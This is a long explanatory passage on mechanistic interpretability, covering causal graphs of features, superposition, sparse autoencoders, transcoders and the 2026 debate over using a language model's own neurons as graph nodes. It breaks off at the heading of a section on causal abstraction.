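# Causal graphs of features: mapping how concepts interact inside a language model

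## What a causal graph of features is

A causal graph of features is a map of part of the computation inside a neural network. Each node is a feature, a piece of the network's internal activity that tends to respond to one recognisable concept, and each arrow shows that one feature influences another. For a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the graph runs from the words of a prompt through intermediate features to the next word the model produces. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, build these graphs because a model's output doesn't show how the model arrived at it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that refuses a user's request. An internal representation of toxicity may have led to the refusal, or the model may have reacted to a superficial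 correlate, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. Both explanations predict the same behaviour on that prompt, but they predict different behaviour on other prompts.

### From a prompt to the next word

Most language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in Pythia-70M, a small research model). This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds its output to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) likens the stream to a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

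Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. The attention heads run in parallel, and each copies information from the residual stream at some token positions into the stream at another. Separate weights determine where a head copies from and what it copies. The MLP layer then processes each position separately. It computes many weighted sums of the numbers in the stream, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function to get the activation of one neuron, and adds a weighted mix of those activations back into the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

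The unfinished sentence "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The vector for the final "to" initially contains no information about either name, so attention heads have to bring "Mary" there from an earlier position. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran 100,000 such sentences through GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences, and the average difference across all of them was 3.56.

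### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons are difficult to use as the nodes in a map of this process because some respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and found some neurons that are easy to interpret, such as those that respond to curves at a given angle and one that responds to dogs' heads in any pose. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which share no subtle common property. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and they make the connections between neurons ambiguous too. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which can't be examined separately.

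The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons. A space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

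The pentagon also shows the price. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully active, a readout along either neighbour registers about 0.31 of full activity (the cosine of 72 degrees). A readout along the two far arrows gives about −0.81. The network's nonlinear function, which turns negative numbers into zero, removes the second error but leaves the first. Such interference costs little as long as features are rarely active together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) puts the conditions into one chain of inequalities:

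active features ≪ neurons ≪ features ≪ possible patterns of active features

The demonstration used toy networks, and Elhage, Hume and their co-authors say it is very unclear how much of it generalises. The layer sizes in a real transformer give a separate reason to expect crowding in its residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. The stream's individual coordinates also have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

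What exactly counts as a feature remains unsettled. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three definitions. "Any function of the input" is too broad, since it would admit a mixture like cat-plus-car. "A property that humans understand" leaves out anything useful that a network has found and people have not. The third, which the paper adopts while admitting that it is slightly circular, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. In practice researchers work with something looser: a feature is a unit of description of a model's activity, usually a learned direction, that tends to respond to one concept. The activation vector is then approximately a sum,

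$$x \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots$$

where each $d_i$ is a feature's direction and each $a_i$ its strength on the current input, with most of the strengths at zero. The concept is the verbal label that somebody attaches to a direction, and the label can be wrong even where the direction is useful.

### Finding features with and without labels

Researchers can look for such directions with or without choosing a concept first. In unsupervised discovery, they record a model's activations on a large body of text and train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, to re-express those activations using a few features at a time from a large dictionary. A person or another language model then looks at the texts on which a feature is active and proposes a label. In supervised discovery, researchers start with a concept, such as "the subject is plural", collect labelled examples,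 and look for the concept in the activations. The simplest way is to train a classifier, called a probe.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the difference as one between concepts that a method finds and concepts that researchers give it, and use this to explain some contradictory results. On 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used sparse autoencoder features did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly. This is unsurprising, since an autoencoder's reconstruction holds less information than the original activations. But sparse autoencoders have also found concepts that nobody had thought to specify, which a probe cannot do. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, similarly object to supervised methods because researchers must already know which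 concepts to look for.

Neither kind of discovery explains a behaviour by itself. A dictionary might show that features for "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital" are all active when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, but not whether the "Texas" feature influenced the answer "Austin". Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer* that many active features don't affect the output, and that those that do are often spread over many layers.

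A probe's high accuracy shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. In the refusal example, a probe could detect toxicity very well even if the model's refusals depended entirely on the mention of a demographic group. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, add that a sufficiently flexible probe can learn the task by itself, so its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model. They also distinguish what a model represents from the operations it performs on those representations. A list of features describes the representations, but describing the operations requires arrows between features.

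### Nodes, arrows and interventions

In a causal graph, an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B. Nodes between the input and the output are called mediators. Researchers establish an arrow through an intervention, in which they set an internal value by hand, let the rest of the computation run as usual, and observe what changes downstream.

Marks and colleagues illustrate this with the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers". As their measure m they take the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is", which should be low for the first input and high for the second. To test a node a, one records its value on "The teachers", runs the model on "The teacher", and overwrites the node with the recorded value partway through. The resulting change in m is the node's indirect effect:

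$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a')) - m(x)$$

Here x is "The teacher", a′ is the node's value from "The teachers", and "do" marks a value set by hand. If m rises from −3 to −1, the node has an indirect effect of 2 and carries a good deal of the information about grammatical number. This effect includes every route from the node to the output. The weight of a single arrow is only the direct effect of one node on the next, with the other routes held fixed.

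A neural network already comes with a complete causal graph of this sort. Anyone who has the model's files can list every neuron, head and weight and intervene on any of them. But the graph is far too large to read, and most of its nodes mean nothing to a person. The hard part is choosing nodes that make the computation understandable while keeping the arrows true of the model. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes this choice as a trade-off. Graphs with interpretable nodes take a lot of effort and computing power to prepare, while flexible methods that need no prior hypothesis often produce graphs whose nodes nobody can interpret.

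Graphs also differ in how many prompts they cover. A graph for a single prompt includes only the features active on that prompt, with arrows weighted by how strongly each feature was active. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build most of the graphs in *Circuit Tracing* this way and call them attribution graphs. The Dallas graph, for example, could contain an arrow from "Texas" to "Austin" without showing how the model handles Ohio. A graph meant to hold on all prompts would have to use connections that do not vary with the input. Ameisen and colleagues tried this too and found such connections harder to interpret, because features that never affect each other in practice can still have sizeable weights between them. Marks and colleagues take a middle course by averaging effects over many prompts built on the same template.

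### Scoring a circuit

A circuit is a subgraph, a set of nodes and arrows meant to account for some behaviour. To test one, researchers run the original model with everything outside the circuit ablated, meaning replaced by values that carry no information about the prompt. Zero ablation sets the outside activations to 0. Mean ablation sets each to its average over a reference set of prompts, which preserves whatever is constant across the set. Wang and colleagues chose the mean because later parts of a network may rely on a node's average output as a fixed offset. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, so that the averages would not carry the information that one name occurs twice in the test prompts.

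Circuit faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour survives this treatment. In the version that Marks and colleagues use,

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where M is the whole model, C the circuit, and ∅ the model with every node ablated. Suppose the whole model favours "Mary" over "John" by 4.0 logits, the fully ablated model by 0.5 and the circuit alone by 3.3. Faithfulness is then 2.8 divided by 3.5, or 0.8. For completeness one does the reverse, ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. If the lead drops to 1.2, the score is 0.7 divided by 3.5, or 0.2. The ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so on this scale, confusingly, a lower completeness score is better.

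The second score, completeness, is needed because a faithful circuit can omit other parts of the model that produce the same behavior. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One of them alone is perfectly faithful, but if it is ablated, the other still produces the answer. Its completeness score is therefore 1, as bad as if it did nothing. They found something similar in GPT-2 small, where knocking out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. Their own completeness test is stricter than this score. It removes the same set of nodes from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether the two still perform alike. Their circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference, and the two still performed similarly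 when nodes were removed at random. However, a deliberate search found sets of nodes whose removal made their logit differences diverge by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the full model's original logit difference of 3.56.

Faithfulness scores from different papers are rarely comparable. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the same circuit's score depends heavily on how the ablation is done. Some papers, including *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), measure faithfulness as the distance between the circuit's predictions and the model's, so a perfect score is 0. Scores also depend on circuit size. Marks and colleagues cut one circuit to 86 nodes so that it could be labeled by hand, and its faithfulness was 0.21. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size,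 which is a sensible check but not a demanding one. Every circuit beat all 100 of its random sets.

A score also applies only to the prompts used to measure it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits for the Mary-and-John task on variants of the sentences. One circuit, found on sentences with two people, scored only 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. Even a perfect score would measure only the output. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for a stronger property, which is that the graph's internal steps react to interventions in the same way as those of the original model.

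### From circuits of neurons to circuits of features

The current line of work began in 2020, when Olah and colleagues identified small circuits of neurons directly from the weights of an image classifier. In 2021 Elhage, Nanda and their co-authors applied the approach to tiny transformers without MLP layers, because they had had much less success with those layers. A year later Wang and colleagues published a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Heads and neurons were still hard to label, so in 2023 Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues turned to learned features in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They took a feature that predicts a closing parenthesis and looked for the earlier features that activate it. Full graphs of features followed in 2024. Marks and colleagues built them with sparse autoencoders, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used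 transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues introduced attribution graphs, and Hanna and colleagues released an open-source library that computes them for models of up to 14 billion parameters. The move away from neurons may have been premature. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject–verb agreement.

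## Choosing the nodes: learned features or the model's own neurons

The neurons in a transformer's MLP layers are the obvious candidates for the nodes of a graph. Since 2023 most researchers have instead trained a second network and used its features, because they believed that single neurons mix too many concepts to be worth labelling. The second network takes computing power to train and only approximates the original model's activity. In 2026 several groups returned to neurons and argued that the second network had been at least partly unnecessary.

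### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. Its encoder estimates how strongly each feature is present in an activation vector, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from those estimates:

$$f = g\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the original activation, $f$ contains one number per feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the vectors $b$ are offsets learned in training. The dictionary has more features than $x$ has dimensions. In the SAEs that Arora and colleagues tested, it has eight times as many.

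Training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while keeping most of $f$ at zero. The function $g$ decides which features count as active. Writing $z$ for the encoder's output before $g$, the common choices are:

$$\text{ReLU}(z)_i = \max(0, z_i)$$

$$\text{TopK}(z)_i = z_i \text{ if } z_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries, otherwise } 0$$

$$\text{JumpReLU}(z)_i = z_i \text{ if } z_i > \theta_i, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

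ReLU keeps every positive entry, so training needs an additional penalty, usually proportional to the sum of the activations. This penalty also weakens the features that should be active, an effect called shrinkage. TopK needs no penalty because it fixes the number of active features, but a comma gets as many features as a rare technical term. JumpReLU learns a threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature and passes any value above it unchanged. If the encoder's output is (1.5, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, −0.4), ReLU leaves four features active, while TopK with k = 2 and JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 both leave the first two. If the third entry rises to 0.8, JumpReLU keeps it as well, while TopK still keeps only the first two.

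The reconstruction is never perfect, and the error can matter more than it seems to. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, estimated that inserting a single state-of-the-art SAE into a language model's residual stream usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. This was easy to miss because most papers reported the loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are) on a linear scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0 but is much worse. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that the conversion into compute is hard to do well. These figures describe the SAEs of 2024, but a graph needs SAEs at many layers at once, so the errors accumulate.

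SAEs also have a problem that better reconstruction would not fix. They describe the activations between the model's steps, but the steps themselves remain nonlinear. Suppose an MLP neuron computes max(0, A + B − 1), where A and B are the strengths of two SAE features in its input. If both are 1, the neuron outputs 1. Removing either feature drops the output to 0, so each has an effect of 1, and the two effects add up to 2 even though the output is only 1. If B had been 0 from the start, removing A would have changed nothing. An arrow between SAE features on either side of an MLP layer passes through thousands of such neurons, so its weight depends on which other features are active and on the baseline used for comparison. Methods such as integrated gradients can only average over this dependence.

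### Transcoders

A transcoder gets around the problem by imitating the MLP layer's computation. It looks almost the same as an SAE, but it takes the layer's input $x$ and tries to predict the layer's output $y$:

$$a = g\left(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The loss is again the squared error, here between $\hat{y}$ and $y$, plus a term to keep $a$ sparse. Once the transcoder has replaced the layer, the only nonlinear function left in it is $g$, which acts separately on each feature's summed inputs.

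To see why that makes the arrows linear, follow the path from an active feature s to a feature t in a later layer. The decoder adds the direction of s to the residual stream, scaled by the activation $a_s$. Attention heads may copy it to other token positions. The encoder of t then takes the dot product of its own direction with whatever is in the stream. Adding vectors and taking dot products are linear operations. Copying by attention is linear too, provided that one freezes the attention patterns at their values on the prompt. The same goes for normalisation, in which the model divides the stream by a measure of its overall size before each layer. With both frozen, the input to t before its threshold is

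$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t} + \text{constant}$$

where each $w_{s \to t}$ is fixed for the prompt. If s has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6, it contributes 1.2 to $h_t$ whatever the other features are doing. In the example with A and B, the neuron would itself become a feature with the input 1 + 1 − 1, and each arrow would have a contribution of exactly 1. The threshold has not gone away. If t becomes active only above 1.5, the contribution of 1.2 is not enough by itself, and the sum says nothing about how close t came.

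### Cross-layer transcoders and the replacement model

Ordinary transcoders imitate one layer each, which leads to a great deal of repetition. When a model reinforces the same concept over several layers, each layer's transcoder learns its own version of the feature, and the graph contains a long chain of near-duplicates. Ameisen and colleagues therefore let each feature contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. In such a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the features at layer $\ell$ have the activations

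$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at that layer, and the reconstruction of the layer's MLP output is a sum over all features up to that point:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The reconstruction of layer 3, for example, combines features that read the stream at layers 1, 2 and 3. Training minimises the sum of two losses over all $L$ layers, with $N$ features in each:

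$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \left\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \right\rVert \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The constants λ and c set how strict the sparsity penalty is. tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. For example, tanh(0.5) is about 0.46, tanh(3) is about 0.995, and tanh(6) is practically 1. Doubling the activation of an already strong feature therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the penalty roughly counts active features. The factor in double bars is the length of the feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector. Without it, training could lower the penalty without changing the output, by halving every activation and doubling the decoder vectors.

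Replacing every MLP layer of a model with a trained CLT's reconstruction, while keeping the original attention heads, produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues built one from an 18-layer research model and compared its most likely next token with the original's. With their largest CLT, the two models agreed on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set included only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, to exclude trivially easy tokens. The 50% therefore describes moderately difficult predictions and can't be used to infer agreement on running text. The test is also demanding because each layer of the replacement model receives a stream altered by earlier errors, and the CLT wasn't trained on such streams.

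A replacement model whose output differs from the original's on half of these prompts would be a poor guide to the original. To build an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt by adding error nodes that supply whatever the reconstruction missed. The corrected version matches the original's output exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

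That CLT had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, but its error was nearly twice as high, at 21.7%. Larger dictionaries reduced the error in both models. They also reduced the number of active features in Haiku, but left it about the same in the 18-layer model.

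Ameisen and colleagues also compared their CLTs with ordinary per-layer transcoders and with the model's own neurons. To make the neurons sparse, they set every activation below some threshold to zero and tried a range of thresholds. CLTs beat per-layer transcoders on reconstruction, sparsity and two interpretability scores assigned by a language model, and both kinds of transcoder beat the neurons by a wide margin. The advantage over per-layer transcoders is smaller when compute is taken into account, because CLT features have more decoder vectors. In a 17-layer model, a CLT feature that reads at the first layer needs 17 decoder vectors and one that reads at the last layer needs one, so the average is nine, while a per-layer transcoder feature needs only one. With equal training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about the same on others.

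Ameisen and colleagues estimate how long it would take to train CLTs for the open Gemma 2 models on one H100, a widely used AI chip. A CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter model, trained on a billion tokens, would take about 210 hours. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter model, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take about 3,844 hours, or 18 times as long. Once trained, a CLT can be used to draw any number of graphs for its model. But it is trained on that model's activations, so a new version of the model will generally need a new CLT.

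### The return to neurons

Arora and colleagues reconsidered neurons after these comparisons seemed to rule them out. They pointed out that earlier work had often treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream, as the layer's neurons. The layer computes this output by multiplying its neurons' activations by a matrix called the down projection. The output's coordinates are as arbitrary as the stream's own, but the activations before the down projection are special because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each of them separately.

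They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using subject–verb agreement tasks from Marks and colleagues. In one template, the model must continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". In another, a relative clause separates the subject from the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which needs "does". For each of four templates, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each node affects the choice of verb. They kept the nodes with the largest effects, mean-ablated the others, and checked the result on 40 new pairs.

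Measuring activations instead of output coordinates made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though SAE features still did somewhat better. The remaining gap disappeared when the researchers replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which estimates effects by treating the model's nonlinear steps as locally linear. RelP needs one backward pass through the model instead of the ten needed by their version of integrated gradients. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

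This result is consistent with the poor results for neurons in Ameisen and colleagues. Ameisen and colleagues selected neurons by how active they were, whereas this experiment selected them by how much they mattered to one grammatical choice. A model can need many neurons to write general text and only a few hundred to get "have" right. The experiment also measures how many neurons are involved, which is little evidence of whether a person can make sense of any one of them.

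The later work of 2026 takes up that question, mostly in models whose neurons have two inputs. In such a gated neuron, one dot product with the stream acts as a gate and another supplies a value, and the activation is roughly their product:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, close to zero for very negative inputs. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed vector $w$ to the stream. Since $a$ can be negative, the neuron can push in two opposite directions, called its poles. Gating also makes a neuron's arithmetic less simple than a transcoder feature's. A plain ReLU neuron sums its inputs before applying its nonlinear function, just as a transcoder feature does, but a gated neuron multiplies two sums together. Dividing the credit between them requires a convention, and Arora and colleagues split it equally.

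*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Cammarata in October 2026, makes the broadest claim for neurons. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-wrote *Zoom In*, which helped persuade the field that networks pack unrelated things together. The 2026 essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, describes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. It estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

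Much of the difference comes from how one treats inputs that seem unrelated. Cammarata followed a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains a combination that might look arbitrary to someone who saw only the final neuron. The worry is that, with enough ingenuity, one can find a story that connects almost any two things. Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

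In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper published in November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write short descriptions of them. From a description alone, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's activations with ones that a model had guessed from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the reparable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

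The second result is better evidence that the descriptions capture what a neuron does, because restoring the model's predictions requires getting the strength of the activation about right on each token. Random text is an easier test, since even a vague label such as "chess" would separate a passage about chess openings from a recipe. The method works best where neurons are most active, though, and the descriptions may leave out much of the weaker activity. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed that a neuron becomes easier to interpret as its activation rises.

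Within three weeks, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, checked the sparsity result on 23 open models. It measured how many of its strongest neurons each model had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed on each token increased.

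| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

A graph with 286,000 nodes at every token is useless to a human reader. A CLT has only 88 or 235 active features, but this difference in size overstates its advantage. The CLT's reconstruction errors are large enough to change the next token on half of the test prompts, whereas the neuron counts are for a model whose predictions have barely changed. The subject–verb experiment also showed that a graph of one behaviour doesn't need every neuron that contributes to the text.

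The post also questions Goodfire's choice of model. Tigges and colleagues had left one part of each layer untouched, a shared expert that processes every token. Including it raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons also looked unusually selective, largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look nearly as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model and says the result may not carry over.

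Most earlier studies labelled a neuron by the texts that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name.

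In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a narrower claim than "99% of neurons have one meaning", because a neuron that contributes one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative would not count toward the 1%. The narrower claim is still the useful one for building graphs, since an arrow in a graph for a single prompt only has to describe what the neuron contributed on that prompt. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. If each layer represented concepts differently, arrows between distant layers would be hard to interpret.

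### Superposition in the stream and in the neurons

If neurons are this readable, something must be wrong with the superposition hypothesis, or at least with how people have applied it. Part of the problem is that people have inferred superposition from polysemantic neurons. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, but this can also happen when there are enough neurons for every feature. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, A and B, and the neurons compute A + B and A − B. Both neurons respond to both features, but rotating the axes would separate A from B. The many polysemantic neurons that researchers reported were therefore weaker evidence for superposition than they seemed. A layer in which nearly every neuron had one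 meaning would be much stronger evidence against superposition in that layer.

Cammarata also disputes the original evidence. *Zoom In* described a circuit in which InceptionV1 appeared to spread a car feature over a set of neurons for dogs, and interpreted this as a way of storing the feature for later layers to recover. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron uses that combination. The network's last layer was indeed illegible, but Cammarata attributes this to the architecture. With later architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of space caused the mixing, the smallest versions should have had the most mixed neurons. Instead, their neurons represented broader categories. For example, a small network had one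 neuron for all cars, while a larger network had several for particular kinds.

Image models also provide evidence on the other side. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand. But there are never more principal components than neurons, so the components' success suggests something like the rotated axes of A + B and A − B, rather than a network that represents more features than it has neurons. AlexNet is also older than InceptionV1, so if Cammarata is right about architecture, we would expect its neurons to be messy.

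In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two camps for language models: something like superposition is expected in the residual stream, but none in the MLP neurons. The stream needs compression far more because every layer shares it. Superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and Linsefors doubts that correcting the resulting errors would be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites evidence from VPD, a method that breaks a model's parameters into components. It found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas one would expect more if the neurons were jointly implementing a larger number of hidden units.

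If this is right, SAEs on the residual stream recover directions that the model really has packed together, while a transcoder with many more features than the layer has neurons cuts the neurons' behaviour into finer and finer cases. One observation by Ameisen and colleagues fits this reading. They collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature covered only some of the prompts, and the features became narrower as the dictionary grew. However, a dictionary can split a concept this way whether or not the neurons are in superposition, so the observation doesn't decide the question.

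### What speaks for each kind of node

The strongest argument for neurons is that they are already part of the model. A graph of neurons needs no error nodes for a failed reconstruction, and its units can't be an artefact of training a second network. Obtaining them takes no extra computation. Arora and colleagues add that neurons can be followed through a model's training, whereas learned features would require extra computation for the successive versions. Neurons also seem useful for tasks other than building graphs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text, where they generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, neurons were about as good as trained methods.

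Neurons exist only inside MLP layers, though. The residual stream and attention head outputs have no neurons to use as nodes, and SAEs remain the natural choice of learned dictionary there. SAEs are better suited to studying what the model represents at a given point than how one representation leads to another.

Transcoders work best when someone has to read the whole graph for a prompt and doesn't know in advance which behaviour to look for. They leave about a hundred active units per token, where neurons may leave tens of thousands, and the contributions to each unit add up exactly. Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graph further by merging near-duplicate features across layers. However, the model may actually go through the merged steps one by one, in which case the graph shows a different mechanism from the model's own. Per-layer transcoders keep the model's order of steps and have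 fewer parameters per feature, but they give longer graphs.

Neither of the main comparisons tests the best learned features against the best choice of neurons. Arora and colleagues chose their neurons well but compared them with SAEs in the subject–verb experiment, while Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons selected by activation strength alone. Ameisen and colleagues also say that the rest of their method works with per-layer transcoders or raw neurons, and that they expect something better than CLTs to be developed. If a model already has a published set of transcoders, there is little reason not to use them. Otherwise, it makes sense to try the neurons before using thousands of chip-hours to train a dictionary.

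## Tying features to named concepts with supervision

Labelling a learned feature involves guesswork. Supervised methods avoid it by starting with a named concept, such as the carry in an addition, and looking for the part of the network that represents it.

### Linear probes

A linear probe takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples while the network stays fixed. If the probe is accurate on new examples, $w$ is a direction that separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it.

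However, the network may not use that direction. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) give a thought experiment in *Parasite Features*. They copy a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, then add one neuron to the copy, whose activation is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. A probe could read the subject's gender from this neuron with perfect accuracy, but any arrow leading out of it in a causal graph would be false.

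Researchers have also tried to correct for probes flexible enough to learn the task themselves, for example by weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity. But they never agreed on how complex a probe should be, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### Causal abstraction and the carry

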